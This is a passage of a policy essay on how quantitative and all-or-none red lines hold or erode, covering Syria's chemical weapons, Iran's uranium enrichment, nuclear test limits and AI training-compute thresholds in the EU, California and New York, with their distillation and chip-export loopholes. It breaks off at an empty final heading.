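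3. Is the crossing hard to deny? People may see an event and still be unable to prove who was responsible. In 2014 soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in full view of the world's cameras while Moscow denied that they were Russian troops.

4. Does crossing take one deliberate act? An invasion needs an order, so a threat can be aimed at the person who would give it. Schelling contrasted this with a blockade, which does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. There is no definite moment at which the blockading power has to decide whether to cause a collapse. A line that people can cross only on purpose is also much less exposed to drift.

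5. Does the line lie close to the danger? If most of the harm can happen without anyone crossing it, an intruder has no need to cross. A line can also be drawn too far out. It then forbids a great deal that is harmless, and people with perfectly good reasons will press to have it moved.

Most lines will only partly pass some of these tests. The fifth can also conflict with the others, as the war in Syria showed. In August 2012 President Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons there would be a red line for the United States. The following spring, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) called the distinction between chemical and conventional weapons arbitrary and morally questionable. The United Nations had reported that conventional weapons, which the red line did not cover, had killed more than 70,000 people in Syria in two years, roughly the immediate death toll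 at Nagasaki.

A ban on using chemical weapons does fairly well on the first four tests. An army either uses gas or doesn't, and somebody has to order the attack. Victims' symptoms can reveal it to outsiders, although the Syrian government could and did blame the rebels. (Obama gave away some of this clarity by speaking of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, which turned "no gas" back into "some gas".)

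Suppose Washington had instead forbidden the mass slaughter of civilians. That line would have covered far more of the harm, but it would have been much easier to cross by small steps. Washington would have had to say how many deaths counted as mass slaughter, and over what period. An army that shells a town every day might never give a single order that clearly crosses the line, and it could say each time that it was aiming at fighters.

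Whether the criticism of Obama's line is fair depends on what the line was for. If it was meant to protect Syrian civilians, it missed most of the danger, but if it was meant to keep gas out of future wars, it was in the right place. Anyone applying the fifth test must therefore first say which danger the line is meant to prevent.

### Even "none" needs a definition

One objection is that yes-or-no lines only look absolute. Schelling's drunken soldiers show that even "no foreign troops" has a threshold in practice. West Berlin was also not quite as well defined as it looked. East German territory separated the enclave of Steinstücken from the rest of the city, and the two sides jockeyed over how firm the Western commitment to the enclave was and whether it covered a connecting corridor. "No gas" is also ambiguous. American forces used tear gas in Vietnam, and Washington maintained that the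 Geneva Protocol did not forbid it.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make "none" equivalent to "some". A doubtful case threatens the line when tolerating it gives the intruder an argument for the next one. A government that ignores the drunken soldiers has not accepted that a regiment may follow, and when the soldiers go home the number of foreign troops is zero again. It would have a much weaker argument against an eleventh nuclear explosion if it had already accepted ten. Tear gas is a harder case, because a series of steadily more harmful chemicals could lead from it to nerve gas. The United States did not move from tear gas towards nerve gas in Vietnam, and in 1975 it renounced most first use of tear gas in war. One case proves little, but here uncertainty about tear gas did not erode the rest of the line against chemical weapons.

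Defenders can try to remove the unclear edge by refusing all exceptions, but this makes their threats harder to believe. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would treat "any nuclear missile" launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling observed that unless "any" meant enough missiles to show a deliberate attack, Kennedy was threatening nuclear war over what might have been a single unauthorised launch. An exception for accidents would have made the threat more reasonable, but an intruder would then have known which excuse to prepare.

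It helps to settle the definitions before a crisis. The Geneva conventions specified details such as how to mark the roof of a hospital, and Schelling thought it remarkable how far the enemies of the Second World War kept to them. They could not have negotiated those details while fighting, but the text already existed, so they only had to decide whether to follow it. With enough time to talk, rivals can even agree on a number, as Washington and Moscow later did when they set a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests.

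## Do lines drawn at a number always give way?

Numerical lines do not always give way. As far as seismologists can tell, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to a limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests until they stopped testing. For over a year, Iran stayed below a limit on its uranium that Israel's prime minister had drawn on a cartoon. Syria repeatedly crossed the line against chemical weapons, even though that line is much closer to all-or-none. These cases don't contradict Schelling's argument for all-or-none lines, but they suggest that other things can matter more, such as who measures the quantity and how much a country must give up to stay below the limit.

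### Iran's uranium

In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. To enrich uranium, a country removes some of the other atoms. The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium-235 in what remains.

| Level | Uranium atoms per atom of uranium-235 | When Iran first reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 140 | – |
| 3.5%, for power stations | 29 | 2006 |
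| 20% | 5 | 2010 |
| 60% | 1.7 | April 2021 |
| 90%, for weapons | 1.1 | No reported production by June 2025 |

Enrichment percentages make the early steps look smaller than they are. At 20 per cent, uranium is less than a quarter of the way to weapons grade by percentage, but most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the enrichment work is done by then.

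In September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a picture of a bomb at the United Nations. He wanted the line placed before Iran finished the 20 per cent stage of uranium enrichment, according to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action*. His meaning was unclear at first, as Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport complained in *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, but analysts took the limit to be enough 20 per cent enriched uranium for one bomb. The Belfer Center put that amount at 250 kilograms, and BICOM, a British research group that focuses on Israel, put it at 225.

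Iran had just over 90 kilograms in August 2012. A year later it had made 373 kilograms in all, the Iran Times reported, but had only 186 on hand, because it was turning the rest into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor already had all the fuel it needed and Iran did not explain why it was making more, so the newspaper thought Iran had taken the threat seriously. That seems likely, but Iran had begun converting uranium before Netanyahu's speech and also wanted relief from sanctions, so the red line was probably not its only reason for the conversion.

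In the spring of 2013, Netanyahu said that Iran had stayed below the line, while Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, said that it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. People can dispute even a numerical line because someone has to decide what to count. Iran's total production had already passed 250 kilograms, and a country can turn reactor fuel back into gas for further enrichment, though this takes time.

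That November, Iran agreed to eliminate its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent within six months. The Belfer Center pointed out that this was a success by Netanyahu's own measure, but he called the deal a "historic mistake". The deal let Iran keep enriching to lower levels, and he had always cared about the whole programme.

The fuller agreement of 2015 set new limits on Iran's uranium, a maximum enrichment level of 3.67 per cent and a maximum stock of 300 kilograms, and international inspectors checked both. Iran kept to them for more than three years, though it slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and shipped the excess abroad. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in small steps, at first about sixty days apart. It announced each step and said it would reverse them if it received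 the promised economic benefits. It enriched to 4.5 per cent in July 2019, 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April, a few days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. In 2022, when Netanyahu was out of office, its stock of 20 per cent uranium passed 250 kilograms, and Israel did not go to war over it.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. Neither government had announced that a particular enrichment level or stockpile weight would mean war. Israel cited signs that Iran was working on the weapon itself. Fighting in 2024 had also weakened Iran's air defences and its allies, so an attack was much less dangerous for Israel than before. In Maass's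 model, this is a fall in r, the cost of retaliation. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

Iran's small steps, like the Soviet ones in Cuba, ended in the kind of response they had long avoided. But it came about three years after Iran passed the amount in Netanyahu's red line, and bombing could not remove what Iranian engineers had learned in the meantime.

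### 150 kilotons and zero

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. No physical threshold separates 150 kilotons from 160. This line should have been easy to wear down by Schelling's reasoning, especially because the two countries did not ratify the treaty for 16 years and in the meantime only promised to observe it.

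The negotiators expected some accidental breaches of the limit, because weapon designers cannot predict an explosion's power exactly. Their solution, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, was that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. In practice, this allowance let both governments treat a small breach as an accident, although a government determined to cheat might have used it to increase the power of its tests gradually.

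Measurement caused a much longer argument. Each side estimated the power of the other's tests from the waves they sent through the ground. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of these waves than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked stronger at a distance than an equal American one. Suppose, using typical values, that the difference is 0.35 on the magnitude scale and that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in power. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would then overstate its power by a factor of

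10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9.

A permitted test of 60 kilotons would look like a breach at about 175.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact and as a reason to distrust further agreements. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced the accusations to a failure to allow for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged the accusations more harshly because American scientists had published the proper methods several years before the negotiations.

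Better measurement eventually ended the argument. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described an American technique called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing shows how powerful the explosion was. In 1988 each country measured one of the other's tests on site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The final rules also required seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, so the other side would be monitoring tests well below the limit.

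The limit also forbade little that either country needed. Both countries were moving towards smaller warheads, and designers could test a large weapon at reduced power. The limit's success therefore doesn't show that it would have restrained a government with a strong reason to exceed it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. The United States interprets this as a "zero yield" standard, under which an experiment may not start a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This yes-or-no line has held well, at least for open tests. Although the treaty has never entered into force, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

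The recent accusations concern explosions that outsiders might miss. Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of experiments that break the zero-yield standard. In February 2026 it accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. Both countries deny the charges. The treaty's monitoring network, which can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, had not identified a Chinese test on the alleged date.

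The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, had asked how small an explosion monitors could reliably detect and how accurately they could measure one. Enforcing a limit of 150 kilotons depends mainly on accuracy, which scientists were able to improve. Enforcing a total ban depends on detecting the smallest explosions, and no network can reliably detect explosions below a certain size. This gap is tolerable because a country that cheats with such small tests gains less than one that can test at full power, but a yes-or-no line like a total ban is still harder to verify than the 150-kiloton limit.

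### Chlorine in Syria

President Obama's 2012 line against chemical weapons had most of the clarity that Schelling recommended, and the Syrian government still crossed it gradually. Reports of small attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, began in the spring of 2013. The Obama administration took until June to conclude that the Syrian government was responsible, and then promised military help to the rebels. In August a much larger sarin attack outside Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American estimate. Obama prepared to strike but asked Congress for approval first. Before Congress voted, Russia brokered a deal under which Syria joined the treaty against chemical weapons and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

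The threat of force behind Obama's red line helped to remove most of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile, which air strikes could not safely have destroyed, although critics often cite this episode as proof that the line was empty. Syria's later behaviour is better evidence of erosion.

From 2014, Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but lets countries keep it to purify water. Most attacks killed few people, and investigators took months to establish who was responsible. Western governments condemned the attacks but did not use force. In April 2017, the Syrian government used sarin again and killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. A year later, a chlorine attack at Douma killed more than 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France launched air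 strikes.

Western governments had in effect replaced "no chemical weapons" with a threshold that depended on which chemical Syria used and how many people it killed. Tolerating an exception doesn't always lead to something worse, and the use of tear gas in Vietnam had not. Chlorine use may not have led to the use of sarin in 2017 either, since Syria had used sarin before and had evidently kept some means of making it.

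### Do people overlook gradual change?

One popular explanation for salami tactics is that people fail to notice slow change. For years the most direct evidence came from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its first study, 76 people looked at 16 pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the jar's value. They could reject the estimate or approve it by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They received 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one round in ten and took away $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far out.

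For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14, passing the permitted margin in round four. Both groups then saw the same six inflated estimates. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for people who had seen the jump. The difference was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Greed can't explain much of the difference, because approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and risked an average penalty of 50 cents.

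Three further studies, with 74, 148 and 65 people, gave similar results. In the last, participants earned money only for judging correctly, yet they still approved 19 per cent of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise, compared with 3 per cent after a jump.

These findings are now weak evidence. Bazerman helped with a direct replication of one of the studies, and it failed to confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site about the data behind papers written with Francesca Gino, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman had never had the raw data. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025 after investigating data in other papers, but she denies falsifying any data.

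Big Think quotes a separate study of people's own cheating, which found that 60 per cent of participants cheated for a large reward after working up to it through smaller ones, compared with about 30 per cent of those who had had no earlier chance to cheat. This is some evidence that small steps make the next one easier for the person taking them, but it isn't evidence about whether an observer would notice.

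*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) provides better evidence about observers. In its experiments, with 799 people, some participants saw a record of whether a town's lake had frozen each winter, and others saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures with an equally strong warming trend. People who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means that a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time.

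*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, adds that people who saw the lake record even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The result was similar with data from real lakes. These findings support Schelling's view that yes-or-no differences stand out. They also suggest looking for a yes-or-no event that a gradual change will bring about, as warming does when a lake stops freezing. But the participants only rated what they saw and didn't have to decide whether to do anything expensive about it.

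Failing to notice is in any case only one way to lose to salami tactics, since the defender in Maass's model sees every step.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

Another group of experiments tests whether people will cooperate to stay on the safe side of a number. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into 50 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Some groups knew that the danger point was exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150.

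The width of that range determines whether a selfish player should help. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its small return. If the range is R chips wide, each extra chip within it reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros on average. If the other players are doing their share, another chip is worth buying when

15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

Theory therefore predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than about 16 chips and fail when it was wider.

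| Danger point | Width of range | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 for certain, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None for certain, 1 with a small chance | 18% |

A slightly wider range made cooperation collapse. Players also stopped keeping their promises, although the average danger point and their opportunity to make promises were the same.

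Hurlstone, White and Newell replicated this finding in a weaker form in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, in which 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds. Groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the danger point and a 42 per cent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132. Most of them then aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and only two groups in ten reached the $132 that would have made them safe. Another $2 from each player would have raised $120 to $132. People given a range seem to pick a focal number within it, which may not be safe.

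*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a newer 750-person experiment by the same researchers, varied how much the groups had to give up. When safety required half of their money, uncertainty about the danger point made no significant difference to contributions. When it required three-quarters, 64 per cent of groups gave enough to avoid a known danger point, and 28 per cent gave enough to reach the midpoint of the range when the point was uncertain. More than a third of groups failed even when they knew exactly how much was needed.

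In these games a plain number often guided groups of strangers, so a line doesn't have to mark a yes-or-no difference to work. But the computer imposed the loss automatically, so players couldn't weaken the penalty, negotiate over it or doubt that it would come. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a climate tipping point as a punishment imposed by nature, which deters people only if they know fairly precisely where it begins. Otherwise countries have to punish each other, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade restrictions. Most red lines also depend on governments to impose the punishment. For example, a uranium stock of 250 kilograms has no automatic consequence, so some government must decide to act.

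### What keeps a number in place

The players in these experiments were mostly students and internet volunteers, each deciding alone with small sums at stake. Governments and companies keep records and can pay people to compare this year with ten years ago, so they should be less likely to overlook a slow change. But they also have internal disputes, and the analyst who notices the change may not be the person who can act on it. Findings about perception are therefore a weak guide to how governments and companies will behave.

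The logic of Barrett and Dannenberg's game probably carries over better, because it depends on costs and probabilities that organisations also face. Its numbers do not carry over, and Hurlstone and colleagues warn against equating the stakes in their game with those of real climate policy. In the games, a disaster also hurt every player equally. A company that takes a dangerous step may keep the profit while others bear most of the harm, which would give it less reason to hold back than any player had.

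The historical cases are few and differ in many ways, but the limits that held shared several features. Outsiders could measure the quantity and did so long before it reached the limit. The restrained side could stay below the limit without giving up much, Iran by making reactor fuel and the superpowers by testing smaller bombs. (Staying below can be too easy, as when a chipmaker designs a product to fall just under an export limit.) Each side also had a reason to keep the arrangement going. Iran exceeded its limits after the United States withdrew the benefits it had offered in exchange for them, although inspectors could still measure the uranium as well as before.

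A number also has to keep representing the same degree of danger. After 2012, Iran installed centrifuges that enrich uranium several times faster. A stock of 250 kilograms at 20 per cent was still roughly enough for one bomb, but other countries would have had much less time between noticing it and facing a weapon.

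## Do compute thresholds keep their meaning as AI improves?

Lawmakers have often used training compute to set thresholds for advanced AI. A compute threshold resembles the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in that engineers can estimate the quantity and most developers can stay below the limit without giving up much. But a kiloton does the same damage now as it did in 1974, while developers get more capability out of each operation every year. Models below a compute threshold can therefore become as dangerous as the ones lawmakers wanted to cover, even if nobody crosses the threshold or moves it.

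### What passing each line triggers

The first American compute threshold lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the first model to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

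The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and to restrict a model's access to the European market.

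California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to companies that have trained a model above that threshold and earn more than $500 million a year.

None of these laws requires a developer to stay below a compute threshold. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market comes closest to a red line, but the Commission can use it against a company for neglecting its duties, not for using too much compute.

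The European threshold also creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can try to show that its model lacks them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level isn't fixed. A model that qualifies today might therefore not qualify in three years, with its abilities unchanged, because other models have overtaken it. The same rising baseline makes each new model's marginal risk look small. A moving standard suits a law meant to monitor the leading models, but it is less suited to a fixed danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer once a stronger model exists.

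### More ability from the same compute

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3.

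Suppose efficiency triples every year. What takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years' time.

| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency grows 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² |

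Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could use well below the European threshold of compute and still match a model trained at that threshold three years earlier.

Some capable models have already been trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and describes both as near the frontier in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-R1 was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, with about a fifth of the compute.

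Ho's estimate is for how well models predict text, and there may be no single rate for the abilities that worry people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. But cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so this is only indirect evidence about training compute.

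### Compute after the main training run

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training, the long first stage, teaches it to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then makes it better at particular kinds of work, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training.

That changed with "reasoning models", which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. A company that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The European count includes both stages, so the lower total reflects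 a real drop in the compute used.

According to Epoch, this is probably how OpenAI released a better model with less compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates, with low confidence, used about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

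Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and it was short of time as well as chips. Epoch therefore expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Still, training compute can fall while ability rises, as it did with GPT-5, and a regulator who looked only at the compute used in the final run would have concluded that GPT-5 needed less attention than GPT-4.5.

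A model also uses compute each time it answers. It often does better if it works on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, and customers can run many copies at once, so a customer with a large enough budget can get more out of a model long after its training ends. The European rules leave out the compute used to answer because they count only compute that improves a model before deployment. When a company doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch normally estimates it from the model's test scores, but not for reasoning models, because some of their performance comes from the extra compute they use while answering.

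### Distilled and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's knowledge with a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the parent, but must count the compute used to generate private training material with it, including material later discarded. Generating this material usually takes much less compute than training the parent.

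Suppose training a parent model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, generating the student's training data takes 10²⁴, and training the student takes 4 × 10²⁴. The student's official total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold, although it could not exist without a parent that used five times the threshold. The guidelines partly close this gap by treating whatever a company develops from its own large training run as the same model. The gap is widest when one company distils another's model. New York's legislature tried to address it directly in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered any model distilled from one above the Act's compute threshold if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

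A similar gap opens when companies modify each other's models. The Commission did not want every business that adjusts a model to take on its maker's duties. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is above the European line, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

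Under the one-third rule, two companies can together push a model past the threshold without either having to report it. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it, and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company added only 22 per cent of the original amount, so by this rule neither has anything to report. Several companies in a row could each add just under a third. If each treats the model it received as the original, three of them could multiply the total by almost 1.33³, or about 2.4.

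The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, judges each case separately and can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. It also observes that few modifications were near a third in 2025. California avoids the problem by adding the compute used for modifications to that used for the original training and comparing the total with its 10²⁶ threshold.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

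These gaps can arise without anyone trying to defeat a red line, but the slicing of American limits on selling AI chips to China was deliberate.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, based on how many operations the chip performs a second and how precise they are. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a version of its next chip, the H100, with a similarly reduced data speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the base model for DeepSeek-R1, though its engineers had to work hard to get around the slower connections.

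In response, the department dropped the test of connection speed in October 2023, so companies could no longer avoid the limit by slowing the connections. It also added a test of processing power per unit of chip area, to stop companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one. Sellers now had to notify the government about some chips with scores of 2,400 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370.

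The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, but it could read from memory roughly a fifth faster. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is producing long answers, so the H20 was well suited to the reasoning models that arrived a year later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day, but the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

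It reversed that decision three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. In January 2026 the department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case. The government had tightened the limit twice in response to small steps, and then loosened it much further in one large step.

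Every Nvidia chip complied with the rules in force when it was designed, so the company didn't have to hide what it was doing. In Altman's terms the line was incomplete, and Nvidia's engineers could see from the published numbers exactly how much performance they could keep. The government could see each new chip and still took roughly a year to respond. Some buyers also broke the rules. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

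### Should an outdated line go up or down?

By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 published models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that it thought probably fell below that threshold but couldn't rule out. The main attraction of compute is that it can be measured, but developers often don't publish their figures. When Epoch infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection said that one of its models had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch listed it at 10²⁵ anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. More efficient training could equally explain the improvement.

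Few models had passed 10²⁶ by then. Epoch AI's list has Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch puts the later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Because the compute used for leading models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

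Newer evidence complicates that projection. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its leading models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and often "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even so, some of the models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier do not exceed the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic is still subject to those laws if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶, but the duties that apply to individual models cover only those above the threshold.

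European governments have mostly wanted to raise the EU's compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for this to spare local companies, and experts including Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself and, according to its own FAQ, must do so when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵.

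The law firm Pinsent Masons gives reasons for moving the threshold in either direction. Raising it would reduce the burden on companies, while lowering it would take account of how much DeepSeek showed a developer can do with less compute. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few leading models should rise as they grow, while one meant to mark a certain degree of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. A government that raises the threshold "to keep up with technology" may think it is making a technical correction when it has switched from marking danger to picking out the leading models.

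Lowering the threshold every year would be difficult too. If the Commission had divided 10²⁵ by three each year for three years, the threshold would now be about 3.7 × 10²³. One model in the guidelines used that much training compute, and it has 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so it is small enough to run on a phone. Efficiency gains are largest for developers who know the best methods, so a threshold low enough to cover the most skilled developer's dangerous model would also cover many harmless ones. The developers of those harmless models would then press to have the threshold raised.

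### Why regulators still count compute

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect guide to ability and still considers it the most suitable one available. Its best feature is that developers can estimate it in advance, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they will run, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they will achieve. For 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of it, the calculation is

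10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The company will have planned its training compute long before the main run starts, so under the guidelines it should estimate the total beforehand and notify the Commission before training if the total will pass 10²⁵. Tests of a model's abilities can't give that much warning, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent in the estimate, much as the test ban treaty allowed for slight, unintended breaches.

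Compute also works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and lets the Commission add others that are equally capable. For a long time, new abilities usually appeared in the largest models first and reached smaller ones later, so the threshold gave regulators some time to study them. GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026 suggest that this pattern is becoming less reliable, so the power to add models below the threshold matters more every year. But the threshold applies automatically, while the Commission has to choose to use that power, usually against a developer's objections.

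### Lines further from the danger

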